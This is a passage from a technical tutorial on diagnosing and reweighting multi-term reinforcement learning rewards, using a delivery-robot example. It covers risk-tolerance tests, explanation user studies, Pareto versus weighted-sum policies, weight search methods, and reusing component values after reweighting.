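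A single comparison is easy to satisfy, so collecting more is useful. Suppose the same operator says that the robot should pass one pedestrian on a wide pavement rather than use 3 extra watt-hours on a detour. This requires w₃ < 3w₄, but the earlier judgement requires w₃ > 4w₄, so no weights can satisfy both. With many comparisons, a linear program (a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities) can check whether any weights satisfy them all.

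If no weights match the operator's judgments, the operator may have been inconsistent, or the reward may treat different situations as the same. For example, squeezing past a frail person in a crowd and passing someone on a wide pavement both count as one close pass. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that autonomous driving depends on context such as the region and the weather. The robot's reward may need a close-pass term that accounts for crowding.

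Reweighting can repair the behaviour only if this test is passed, but passing doesn't guarantee a repair. The new weights make the reference score higher than the agent's old behaviour, but retraining may find a third behaviour that scores higher than both.

### How much risk the weights accept

A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still have badly wrong weights. Suppose a car earns 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The order is right, but the agent has to choose between staying parked and a trip that might go wrong. If the chance of a crash is q, driving is better whenever

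10(1 − q) − 50q > 0,

which means q < 1/6. The agent should drive even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. If the designer tolerates only one crash in 1,000 trips, the penalty C must satisfy 0.999 × 10 = 0.001 × C, so C = 9,990. That is about 200 times the original penalty.

Knox and colleagues turn this calculation into a general test. It compares a safe default B with a gamble that ends in success C or failure A. The indifference point is the chance of success, p, at which the gamble and the default are equally good:

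G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).

In the example, p is 5/6. Converting this into kilometres per collision makes it easier to judge. If each crash happens halfway through a trip, the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a successful trip. With 10-kilometre trips, a collision every 55 kilometres is acceptable under the original penalty, and a collision every 9,995 kilometres is acceptable under the larger one.

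Knox and colleagues applied the test to the nine driving rewards from their comparison of crashing and staying parked. The two that had ranked those outcomes correctly still allowed far too much risk. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The estimate is rough, since it multiplies police-reported collision rates by 37 to account for alcohol, but an error in it is unlikely to explain so large a gap. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

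This test can show when a weight is at fault. If the reward has accurate terms for success and collisions, and the only problem is that it accepts too much risk, then increasing the collision weight is the right repair. People still have to decide how much risk to tolerate.

A very large collision penalty may stop the agent from learning, because an untrained car crashes often and may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues still argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

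### Separating learning faults from reward faults

MacGlashan and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem in a simulation of a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The robot earned reward for moving forward and received a penalty for falling, but early in training it often stood still. The component values showed that its estimated reward from forward movement was almost zero, and the falling penalty had much more influence on its actions.

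The robot stood still early in training because of a problem with exploration, though a developer could easily conclude that the penalty was overweighted. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about falling before it has any experience of successful walking. MacGlashan and colleagues raised the penalty's weight gradually from 0.01 to 1 during training. Over ten runs, these robots made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training updates than robots trained with a constant weight of 1. The robots trained with the constant weight eventually learned good policies too, and the final reward was the same, so the original weight was compatible with good walking.

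They also plotted each term's share of the total influence over one run of a trained walker. Forward progress had the largest share except at two points, where the falling penalty did. The first was the edge of a pit, where the robot briefly had to regain its balance. The second was an obstacle where the robot got stuck and stood still instead of risking a fall. Avoiding the pit was sensible. Standing still may also have been sensible, but if a better-trained robot could have climbed over the obstacle, this one needed more exploration. The influence looks similar in both places, so the developer has to find out whether the obstacle is passable.

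Other learning faults appear as a mismatch between predicted and actual rewards. For example, the Lunar Lander agent could not tell how long it had been motionless, and changing the landing weight would not have given it that information. After MacGlashan and colleagues added the information to the agent's inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns near the end of an episode rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

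Reward decomposition can also cause a fault in learning. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a basic version of their decomposed agent performed much worse than a standard agent with the same reward in a simulation of a four-legged robot called Ant. Episodes rarely ended early in failure, so the agent had few such examples to learn from, and its large prediction errors on them made training unstable. When the researchers removed the early endings, the two agents performed much more similarly. A developer can therefore check for this kind of fault by training a standard agent on the same reward. If the unwanted behaviour disappears, the developer should look for a fault in the decomposed training before changing a weight.

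### How well people read the explanations

All these tests depend on the developer understanding the explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested such understanding with 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, they predicted which of four areas it would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

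The participants saw reward bars, which show the component values, saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that affect the agent's predictions, both, or neither. Those who saw both gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than those who saw no reward bars (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

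Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and showed no sign of improving with practice. For one decision, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly. For three others, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with none had the highest. Some participants in the group with both explanations said they found the amount of information confusing.

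The result most relevant to reweighting concerns an error in the component values. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it attacked enemies, although its trained policy appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. It had learned with decomposed SARSA, so its values included the effects of random attacks it made while exploring. Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed this error, and all 8 had seen reward bars. Someone who missed it could easily decide that the friendly-damage penalty had too much weight. Experienced developers might notice more, but the study did not test them.

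Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave people a task closer to the developer's. Online participants saw several agents with different rewards and judged which of two reward terms each agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people took part in a study with a simulated highway and 159 in one with the game Pacman. Half of the conditions in each study included component values. The researchers also varied the example situations, either sampling them at random from the agent's play or choosing them with HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects situations where the choice of action matters most.

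Component values significantly improved accuracy in both studies, while HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pacman. Participants still had difficulty comparing rewards of similar size. For a highway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants who saw component values judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time when HIGHLIGHTS selected the situations and 44% when they were sampled randomly. Without component values, accuracy was 26% with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random samples. In the highway study, participants' confidence did not differ between conditions, so it did not indicate who had judged the agent correctly.

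These results show that people can read component values, but not that the values are a safe basis for a repair. Septon and colleagues judged what the Pacman agents preferred from both their play and their component values, so participants could succeed by reading the values as the researchers had. The agents also used HRA, whose component values were misleading about the gold term in Cliffworld. And no participant had to decide whether a priority was wrong or how to correct it.

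Knowing the reward sizes would not have helped the participants either. A normal pill was worth 1 point and a ghost at least 20, but the agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many of them.

### One decision or a pattern

Even a correct explanation of one decision may not apply to the next. Suppose energy explains the robot's close pass in the market, but progress was the deciding factor in 85 of its last 100 close passes. Cutting the energy weight would leave most of the problem in place. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue in *BXRL* that an explanation of one action or episode may overfit its particular circumstances. Their example is a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests, where each choice may be reasonable and only the pattern needs explaining.

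They propose making the pattern itself the thing to explain. A behaviour measure is any function m that assigns a number to a policy, with a larger number for a policy that shows the behaviour more strongly. For the delivery robot, a developer could collect 500 situations in which a pedestrian is less than two metres ahead and define

m(π) = the average of π(keep speed | s) over those situations.

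A value of 0.6 means the robot keeps its speed with an average probability of 60%. Because the situations are fixed, the developer can calculate m for any version of the policy without running the robot again.

Rachum and colleagues demonstrated a measure on a simulated highway. The reward subtracted 1 for a collision and added up to 0.4 per step for speed and 0.1 for staying to the right. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the extra speed reward outweighed the extra collision penalties. The researchers hand-picked six situations in which the agent's action had led to a crash two steps later, built a collision measure from them, and tracked it through training.

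In their proposal, Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing explanation methods could be adapted, but they did not implement the adaptations. The methods would trace a behaviour to training experiences, inputs, or a small change in the policy. None would trace it to reward terms, which is what a developer adjusting weights needs. For now, the developer can compare component values in each of the 500 situations and count how often removing a term would change the robot's preferred action.

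The choice of situations also affects the result. Rachum and colleagues point out that one policy may start to overtake 20 metres behind a car and another 10 metres behind it. A measure based only on the 20-metre position would miss the second policy's overtaking. A retrained agent may also never visit some of the chosen situations, in which case its actions there may be meaningless.

### Why influence is not a recommended weight

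A weight should express how much of one outcome the designer would give up for another, whereas a term's influence is its effect on the current agent in particular situations. So even if reliable figures show that energy has more influence than safety, that alone doesn't mean energy's weight is too high.

Suppose a developer decides that close passes should count twice as much as energy when comparing the robot's routes. The hill route avoids one close pass and uses 4 extra watt-hours. With the close-pass weight fixed at 5, the rule gives an energy weight of 0.625, so one close pass is equivalent to 8 watt-hours. On another trip, a detour avoids one close pass for only 1 extra watt-hour. The same rule now gives an energy weight of 2.5, so one close pass is equivalent to 2 watt-hours. The energy weight has quadrupled even though the developer's view of pedestrians and energy has not changed.

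Low influence is just as ambiguous. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues found several terms that never had much influence and suggested that these might be unnecessary or need more attention. A penalty can also have little influence because it is working, just as landing can seem unimportant to an agent that is good at it. A developer who cut the close-pass weight because its influence was low could bring the close passes back.

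Knox and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for editing a reward after watching an agent. They think that, except when changing a separate shaping reward, a designer should make such an edit only if the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the task should reward. The robot's operator could meet this standard by seeing the trip through the market and realising that avoiding a close pass was worth 10 watt-hours.

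## Choosing the new weight

An operator who would use 10 watt-hours to avoid a close pass, or who has worked out an indifference point, can turn that judgement directly into a ratio of weights. Many operators can't put a number on the trade-off but may know how they want the robot to behave. The developer then has to find a weight that produces that behaviour.

### Four policies and one weight

Suppose the operator reduces the delivery robot's reward to two terms, counted over a shift without a discount:

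reward = deliveries − w × near-misses.

Near-misses are the close passes from the earlier examples, and w is the number of deliveries the robot should give up to avoid one near-miss. The robot can learn four policies: driving through the market at full speed (A), keeping to the side streets (B), driving through the market slowly (D), and staying parked. The table gives the average totals per shift and the return at five weights.

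| Policy | Deliveries | Near-misses | w = 0.5 | w = 1.1 | w = 1.3 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | −2 | −10 |
| B | 7 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 5.35 | 5.05 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 8 | 2.5 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B tie when 10 − 4w = 7 − 1.5w, which gives w = 1.2. B ties with staying parked when 7 = 1.5w, or w ≈ 4.67. So A is best below 1.2, B is best from 1.2 to 4.67, and staying parked is best above that. D beats A only when w is above 1.33 and beats B only when w is below 1, so it is never the best policy.

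More than doubling the weight, from 0.5 to 1.1, does not change the robot's behavior. Raising it a little further, to 1.3, results in 2.5 fewer near-misses and 3 fewer deliveries per shift. The behavior does not change again until the weight passes 4.67, when the robot stops leaving the depot.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that arbitrarily small changes in a reward can cause such jumps. If two actions tie for best, an agent that chooses evenly between them takes each half the time. Adding any bonus to one, however small, makes it the only best action, so the optimal agent then takes it every time. The developer can't detect this jump from the return. At w = 1.2 both A and B score 5.2, so the best score falls from 5.6 to 5.05 without a jump as the weight goes from 1.1 to 1.3, even though the behaviour changes completely.

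A real robot has many more than four policies. If it could choose from a range of speeds and routes between A and B, the jump might break up into smaller steps. But some choices, such as which of two streets to take, have no intermediate option.

Even at a weight well below 4.67, a half-trained robot may learn to stay parked. If it makes 3 deliveries with 2 near-misses, it scores below zero at any weight above 1.5.

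### Compromises that no weight selects

An operator could reasonably prefer D, which has 1.5 fewer near-misses than A and one more delivery than B, but no weight selects it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two sets of policies that help to explain why. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. The Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy dominates, which here is all four. The convex hull contains only the policies that are best for some choice of weights, which here are A, B and staying parked.

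The difference is easier to see on a chart with near-misses on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical axis. Policies with the same return lie on a straight line with slope w, and a higher parallel line means a higher return. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it moves up. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) also describes weights as setting the slope of a line that moves until it just touches the edge of what is possible. Making the line steeper moves the touching point from A directly to B. It skips D because D has only 8 deliveries at 2.5 near-misses, while the straight line from A to B is at 8.2.

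*ParetoChat* (2026) defines unsupported points, such as D, as undominated points that no weighted sum can select. Points that some weighted sum does select are supported, although *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) warns that the literature defines this term in several conflicting ways. Even a supported policy can be hard to obtain. If D made exactly 8.2 deliveries, it would lie on the line between A and B and tie with both at w = 1.2, but it would not be best at any other weight. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* therefore uses a separate term, extreme-supported, for policies at the corners, such as A and B.

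*A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that unsupported compromises may be the majority of the undominated solutions in problems with whole-number decisions, such as all-or-nothing choices.

D would still pass the earlier test of whether it outscores the agent's current behaviour under any weights. At w = 1.4, D beats A by 4.5 to 4.4, but B scores 4.9, so a well-trained robot will learn B.

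Roijers and colleagues give a similar example from mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. Its owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even if no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. They conclude that this owner's preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum of the two minerals.

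The operator who wants D is in the same position. One rule that would select D scores each policy by its largest shortfall from an ideal of 10 deliveries and no near-misses. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 4 for A, 3 for B, 2.5 for D and 10 for staying parked, so D wins with the smallest. This is a simple form of the Tchebycheff function, which can select any policy on the Pareto front with the right weights. But standard learning algorithms rely on a sum of rewards for individual steps, and the largest shortfall over a shift is not such a sum. The operator could instead limit near-misses to 2.5 per shift, but that also requires more than a new weight.

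### Randomising between policies

The operator may not need D if the robot can switch between A and B. If it picks A with probability p at the start of each shift, and B otherwise, it averages 7 + 3p deliveries and 1.5 + 2.5p near-misses. With p = 0.4, it averages 8.2 deliveries and 2.5 near-misses, which beats D. Roijers and colleagues call this a mixture policy and show that mixtures can match or beat every unsupported policy on average.

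They add that the policies in a mixture should be neighbours on the convex hull. If the robot followed A on 62.5% of shifts and stayed parked on the rest, it would also average 2.5 near-misses but only 6.25 deliveries, which is worse than B on both counts.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) finds that weights can reach all Pareto-optimal policies when policies may randomise, but can miss some when they may not. Randomising fills the dent in the front where D lies, and D is then no longer Pareto-optimal because a mixture dominates it. Two other papers seem to disagree about what weights can reach because their claims cover different policies. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that some choice of weights can recover any Pareto-optimal point, while *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*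 (2024) lists as a limitation that its weighted sums miss the parts of the front that curve inwards.

Even so, a developer can't obtain the 40% mixture by choosing a weight. At w = 1.2, A, B and every mixture of them score 5.2, so maximizing the score doesn't single out the 40% mixture. At any other weight, A or B alone scores higher than the mixture. The developer has to train both policies and separately program the random choice between them.

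Averages may also hide differences between shifts that matter to the operator. With the mixture, the robot has an expected 4 near-misses on two shifts in five, whereas D has 2.5 on every shift. An operator who wants to avoid bad days may still prefer D. Randomising can also be unacceptable in itself, as in Roijers and colleagues' example of flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment. But randomising can be the better choice if the aim is fairness between objectives. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a family of fairness measures and concludes that a search for fair policies should not be limited to deterministic ones.

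A fixed schedule that runs A on two shifts in every five gives the same averages as the mixture without a coin flip. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. If the discount factor γ is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions beats always taking the third on both objectives.

### What a higher penalty guarantees

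Raising the penalty on a term can't increase that term's total if both the old and the new policy are optimal for their weights. To prove this for near-misses, let N(π) be the expected number of near-misses under policy π, and let G(π) be the weighted sum of all the other term totals. The return is then G(π) − wN(π). Suppose that π₁ is optimal at weight w₁ and π₂ is optimal at a higher weight w₂, and nothing else changes. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

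G(π₁) − w₁N(π₁) ≥ G(π₂) − w₁N(π₂)

G(π₂) − w₂N(π₂) ≥ G(π₁) − w₂N(π₁).

Adding the two inequalities cancels G and leaves

(w₂ − w₁)(N(π₁) − N(π₂)) ≥ 0.

Because w₂ is larger than w₁, N(π₂) can't be larger than N(π₁). By the same argument, raising the weight on a desirable term can't reduce its total.

Plotting the best attainable return against w shows the same result. For the robot, the return follows the line 10 − 4w up to w = 1.2, then 7 − 1.5w up to w = 4.67, and then stays at 0. The slope is always minus the number of near-misses. Roijers and colleagues describe such curves as piecewise linear and convex, meaning they consist of straight pieces whose slope never decreases. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the convexity by following the best return through the steps of a standard planning algorithm. If the slope never decreases as w rises,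 the number of near-misses never increases.

The first inequality shows that G can't rise when a positive penalty goes up, so the other terms can't improve as a group, though any one of them can still get better or worse. If the reward also included energy, the robot might use more because the side streets are hilly, or less because it drives more slowly.

It also applies only to the total that the reward uses. If the sensors miss people in wheelchairs, recorded near-misses could fall while real ones rise. If the reward discounts later events, the robot could lower the total by having the same near-misses later in the shift.

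The most serious limit is the assumption that both policies are optimal. Suppose the first training run ends ε₁ below the best possible return and the second ends ε₂ below it. The same steps then give a weaker result:

N(π₂) ≤ N(π₁) + (ε₁ + ε₂)/(w₂ − w₁).

If both runs end 0.1 short of the best return, raising w by 1 could increase near-misses by at most 0.2, but raising it by 0.05 could increase them by as much as 4. Smaller increases therefore give weaker assurance, even though they may look more cautious. For example, a robot trained at w = 1.25 might correctly learn B. If the developer raises the weight to 1.3 and the next run settles on A, the return is only 0.25 below the best, but near-misses rise from 1.5 to 4. The developer might blame the higher penalty when the cause was the training run's failure to find the best policy.

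### Working backwards from a wanted policy

If the developer already knows which policy the operator wants, inequalities can give the weights that make it optimal. For B, the conditions are

- 7 − 1.5w ≥ 10 − 4w, so w ≥ 1.2
- 7 − 1.5w ≥ 8 − 2.5w, so w ≥ 1
- 7 − 1.5w ≥ 0, so w ≤ 4.67.

Any weight from 1.2 to 4.67 satisfies all three conditions. For D, the conditions require w to be at least 1.33 and at most 1, so the developer learns before training anything that no weight will work.

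Real agents have too many policies to compare one by one. In 2000, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from behaviour. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for weighted rewards. In the notation of component values, a policy π that takes action a in state s is optimal if

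Σᵢ wᵢ[Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)] ≥ 0

for every state s and every alternative action b. Here, Qᵢ is the unweighted component value for term i under π. Checking one action at a time is enough, because if no single change of action improves a policy, no other policy is better.

Once π is fixed, the component values are constants and only the weights are unknown, so the inequalities are linear. A robot with 10,000 states and five actions gives 40,000 inequalities, which a linear program can solve without retraining. But the developer first needs the wanted policy, or at least a way to simulate it, and accurate component values for the actions that policy doesn't choose.

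A range of weights usually satisfies the inequalities. Setting every weight to zero always does, because every policy is then equally good. Fixing the delivery weight at 1 rules that out, but w can still be anything from 1.2 to 4.67. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that separates the wanted policy from the others as much as possible. For the four robot policies, this gives w = 3.2, where B scores 2.2 higher than both D and staying parked.

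A wide margin protects against errors in the estimates. If B really has 2 near-misses per shift instead of 1.5, it beats A only above w = 1.5. The developer would then get A with a weight of 1.25 but would still get B with 3.2.

But the weight with the widest margin may not match what the operator wants. If a new street opened that added 2 deliveries and 1 near-miss to B, a robot with a weight of 1.5 would use it and one with a weight of 3.2 would not, although both behaved identically before. The choice of weight within the range should depend on whether the operator would accept that trade.

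Demonstrations can replace a complete policy, but they leave more weights possible. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, some white and some grey. The full policy shows that both colours carry a penalty, and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour. One demonstration from the same policy is also consistent with equal penalties. A demonstration starting in the top right corner, where the agent has to choose between the detour and a grey cell, would have given the same information as the full policy. For the delivery robot, the operator should demonstrate trips where avoiding people means making fewer deliveries.

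The method becomes harder to use as the number of states grows. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that the full set of rewards consistent with a policy can't be estimated efficiently in problems with many states, even under strong simplifying assumptions. A developer with four weights has far fewer unknowns, but still has to estimate what rejected actions would lead to in every state. If the developer checks only some states, the calculated range may be too wide, and the trained agent may find a better-scoring behaviour in an unchecked state.

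### Sweeping a grid of weights

Often nobody can demonstrate the wanted behaviour, so the developer has to see what different weights produce. The simplest way is to train an agent at each of several evenly spaced weights. With w = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 5, ten training runs produce policy A twice, policy B seven times and a parked robot once.

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of reward terms. For a reward with four terms, the developer can fix one weight and try ten values for each of the others, which takes 1,000 runs. Running each combination three times to allow for chance brings the total to 3,000.

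A grid can also miss a useful policy between its points. Suppose the robot could also learn a policy E, with 8.6 deliveries and 2.7 near-misses. It would be best for weights from about 1.08 to 1.33, but the grid has no weight between 1 and 1.5. More generally, Roijers and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many weights, so repeated single runs don't obviously cover them all.

Dichotomic search chooses each new weight from the earlier results. Suppose the developer has trained at w = 0.5 and found A, and at w = 4 and found B. A and B have the same return, 5.2, at w = 1.2, so the developer trains there next. If that gives no higher return, the search between 0.5 and 4 is complete. Every policy's return is a straight line in w, so a policy that does no better than A at 0.5 and 1.2 can't do better in between, and the same holds for B from 1.2 to 4. If E exists, training at 1.2 gives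 a return of 5.36, and the search continues on both sides of 1.2.

Three runs can therefore settle a range that a grid of ten runs could not. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* extends the idea to any number of objectives, for a class of planning problems that solvers can handle exactly. Reinforcement learning isn't exact, so if the run at 1.2 fails to discover E, the search ends with a false conclusion. Repeating the run with different random seeds reduces this risk. The search also can't find D, because it tries only weighted sums.

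### Changing one weight at a time

It takes less compute to start from the current weights and change one at a time. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) did this for a satellite scheduler, using short runs and changes of 20%. Raising and lowering each of four weights takes eight runs, or six if one weight stays fixed as the reference.

The results apply only near the current weights. If the near-miss weight is 0.8, changing it by 20% gives 0.64 or 0.96. The robot chooses A at both values, so the weight appears to have no effect. If the weight is 1.1, a 20% increase gives 1.32, and the robot switches to B.

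This approach also misses changes that require two weights to move together. Suppose a quieter route has one fewer near-miss and one fewer noise complaint, but 2.3 fewer deliveries. If all three weights are 1, the route gains 2 points and loses 2.3. Raising either penalty by 20% brings the gain to 2.2, which is still too little. Raising both by 20% brings it to 2.4, so the robot switches to the quieter route.

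Short runs can also mislead because they only show how a weight affects early learning. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a two-legged robot with a penalty for falling. It often stood still at first, but later walked well under the same penalty. A short test could have made the penalty look far too high.

### Learning policies for every weight

The developer can also postpone the choice and learn a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weight. Roijers and colleagues call this a convex coverage set when the objective is a weighted sum. For the robot, the set consists of A, B and staying parked. The operator then compares the outcomes, such as 10 deliveries with 4 near-misses against 7 with 1.5, and never has to name a weight. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to choose between real alternatives than to judge hypothetical trade-offs. Their example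 is a train line that would improve a transport system but block a beautiful view. A designer may be unable to put a number on the loss of the view.

A coverage set is also useful when the right weights keep changing. In another of their examples, a transport operator has to balance travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planning from scratch each day may take too long, but picking a policy from the set is quick.

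Some methods train a set of separate policies. GPI-LS, described in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trains each policy on one fixed weighting. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) learns a small set of policies and uses experience collected under one weighting to help train policies for others. Other methods train a single network that takes the weights as an input. *AMOR* (2025), a method for controlling characters, samples different weights during training and gives them to the network along with the state, so the developer can later change the weights and see the new behaviour without retraining.

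Learning to behave well at every weight is harder than learning one policy, and much of the effort goes into weights that nobody will use. A single network may also be least reliable near a jump. The delivery robot's network should follow A at w = 1.19 and B at w = 1.21, although its input has hardly changed. If it blends the two, the robot may follow a route worse than either. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found this kind of difficulty in resource-allocation test problems. When small changes in an allocation could cause sudden changes in reward, the networks' results varied more and were further from the Pareto front than in an otherwise similar problem with smooth rewards. In one case, a resource earned nothing until production passed five units, and some networks produced too little to earn anything when they should have produced either more or none.

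A developer who picks a weight from such a network should therefore train a separate agent at that weight and compare the term totals. If the separate agent earns a clearly higher return, the network has not learned the best behaviour for that weight, so the operator has been choosing from the wrong set of outcomes.

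## Applying new weights to a trained agent

After choosing new weights, the developer can train a new agent from scratch, continue training the old one, or apply the new weights to the component values that the old agent has already learned.

| Procedure | Kept from the old agent | Further training | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Nothing | A full run | High cost, and chance differences between runs |
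| Continuing | The policy and usually its value estimates | Often much less than a full run | Leftovers from the old reward distort learning |
| Recombining | The component values | None | The agent misses improvements that take several new decisions |

### Recombining stored component values

Suppose the developer has exact, unweighted component values Qᵢ(s, a) for the old policy π and replaces each weight wᵢ with wᵢ′. The sum

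Q′(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ′Qᵢ(s, a)

is the expected return, under the new reward, of taking action a and then following π. The recombined policy π′ takes the action with the highest Q′ in every state.

Under the new reward, π′ is at least as good as π. Let V′(s) be the expected return of π from state s with the new weights. V′(s) is the Q′ of the action that π takes, or an average of several Q′ values if π chooses at random, so the highest Q′ can't be lower. Taking the highest-valued action once and then going back to π therefore loses nothing. Doing the same in the next state, s₁, loses nothing either, and so on:

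V′(s) ≤ E[R₀′ + γV′(s₁)] ≤ E[R₀′ + γR₁′ + γ²V′(s₂)] ≤ …

R′ is the new reward, and the actions in these expectations come from π′. As the steps continue, the right-hand side approaches the return of π′. The argument requires all the component values to describe the same policy. The component values in drQ eventually do, but those in HRA do not.

But π′ may not be optimal. Suppose the delivery robot learned its policy with a near-miss weight of 0.5, and the developer then raises the weight to 1.3. Two junctions at the start of the robot's shift give it three possible routes.

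| Route | Deliveries | Near-misses | Return, w = 0.5 | Return, w = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on into the market | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Turn off, then turn back to the market | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3.8 |
| Turn off, then take the side streets | 7 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 5.05 |

The side streets are now the best route, but the robot still drives into the market. At the old weight, a robot that turned off at the first junction would have turned back at the second, so the stored value of turning off is for a route that turns back. With the new weights, that value is 3.8, compared with 4.8 for going straight on. The recombined policy would choose the side streets at the second junction, but the robot never gets there. A developer who sees no change might wrongly conclude that 1.3 is too low.

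The stored values are also out of date as soon as the policy changes. If the developer recalculates them for π′, turning off leads to the side streets and scores 5.05, and a second recombination gives the best route. Recalculating requires new experience or a simulator, which the first recombination did not.

An agent can avoid the second round if it has stored values for several policies. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced generalised policy improvement, in which the agent evaluates every stored policy under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. If the developer had kept component values for a side-street policy from an earlier sweep of weights, the robot would find that turning onto the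 side street is worth 5.05 and would turn immediately.

Errors in the reweighted values weaken the guarantee. Barreto and colleagues prove that if every reweighted value is within ε of the truth, the new policy is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best stored one. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 200ε, so an error of 0.1 could make the new policy up to 20 points worse. Raising a weight also multiplies the error in its component value, and the agent may have learned inaccurate values for actions it rarely tried.

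A second theorem limits how far the policy can fall short of the optimum. If one of the stored policies is optimal for weights at distance d from the new ones, the shortfall is at most 2(φd + ε)/(1 − γ), where φ is the largest size of the vector of unweighted rewards in one step. For φ = 1, d = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0, the limit is 40. This is too loose to be much use for judging a particular edit, though the limit shrinks as the stored weights get closer to the new ones.

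Barreto and colleagues tested the idea in a four-room maze, where the rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 sets of rewards, their agents earned more than twice the average return of a method that also reused old policies. The agents kept learning after each change, so their returns reflect new learning as well as the reuse of old policies. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. The reward had a separate distance term for each target, so aiming for an untrained target only required new weights.

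Recombination suits agents that compare a short list of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues' agents instead choose continuous actions with a separate policy network, so changing the weights in the sum does not affect those actions until the policy network trains again.

### Starting afresh or continuing

Training from scratch removes every trace of the old reward, but it can take much longer than continuing with the trained agent. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe training their agent, OpenAI Five, over ten months. During that time they made more than twenty changes to its code, its network and the game, and continued from the old parameters each time. They estimate that restarting after every change would have taken about 40 months.

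Berner and colleagues then trained a second agent from scratch, using only the final version of everything. Training took two months and about 20% of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. They conclude that OpenAI Five, which had been trained continuously through the changes, had levelled off at a lower skill level.

This is a reason to check a continued agent against a fresh one, but it is weak evidence about the effect of changing a single weight. The team made only minor adjustments to the reward, while the network and the game changed substantially. OpenAI Five also spent months training in versions of the game that the second agent never had to learn.

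Another of their experiments is closer to a single edit. They took a skilled agent whose discount gave it a three-minute horizon and continued training it with longer horizons. Its win rate against the original agent rose, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes). Continued training can therefore adapt an agent to a changed return, at least when the old skills remain useful.

### What goes stale when training continues

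The first thing left over from the old weights is the value estimate, which predicts the return from each state. Many algorithms use it to calculate an action's advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected. If the near-miss weight rises from 0.5 to 1.3, the robot's usual shift in the market returns 4.8, but the old estimate still predicts 8, so ordinary shifts look like failures.

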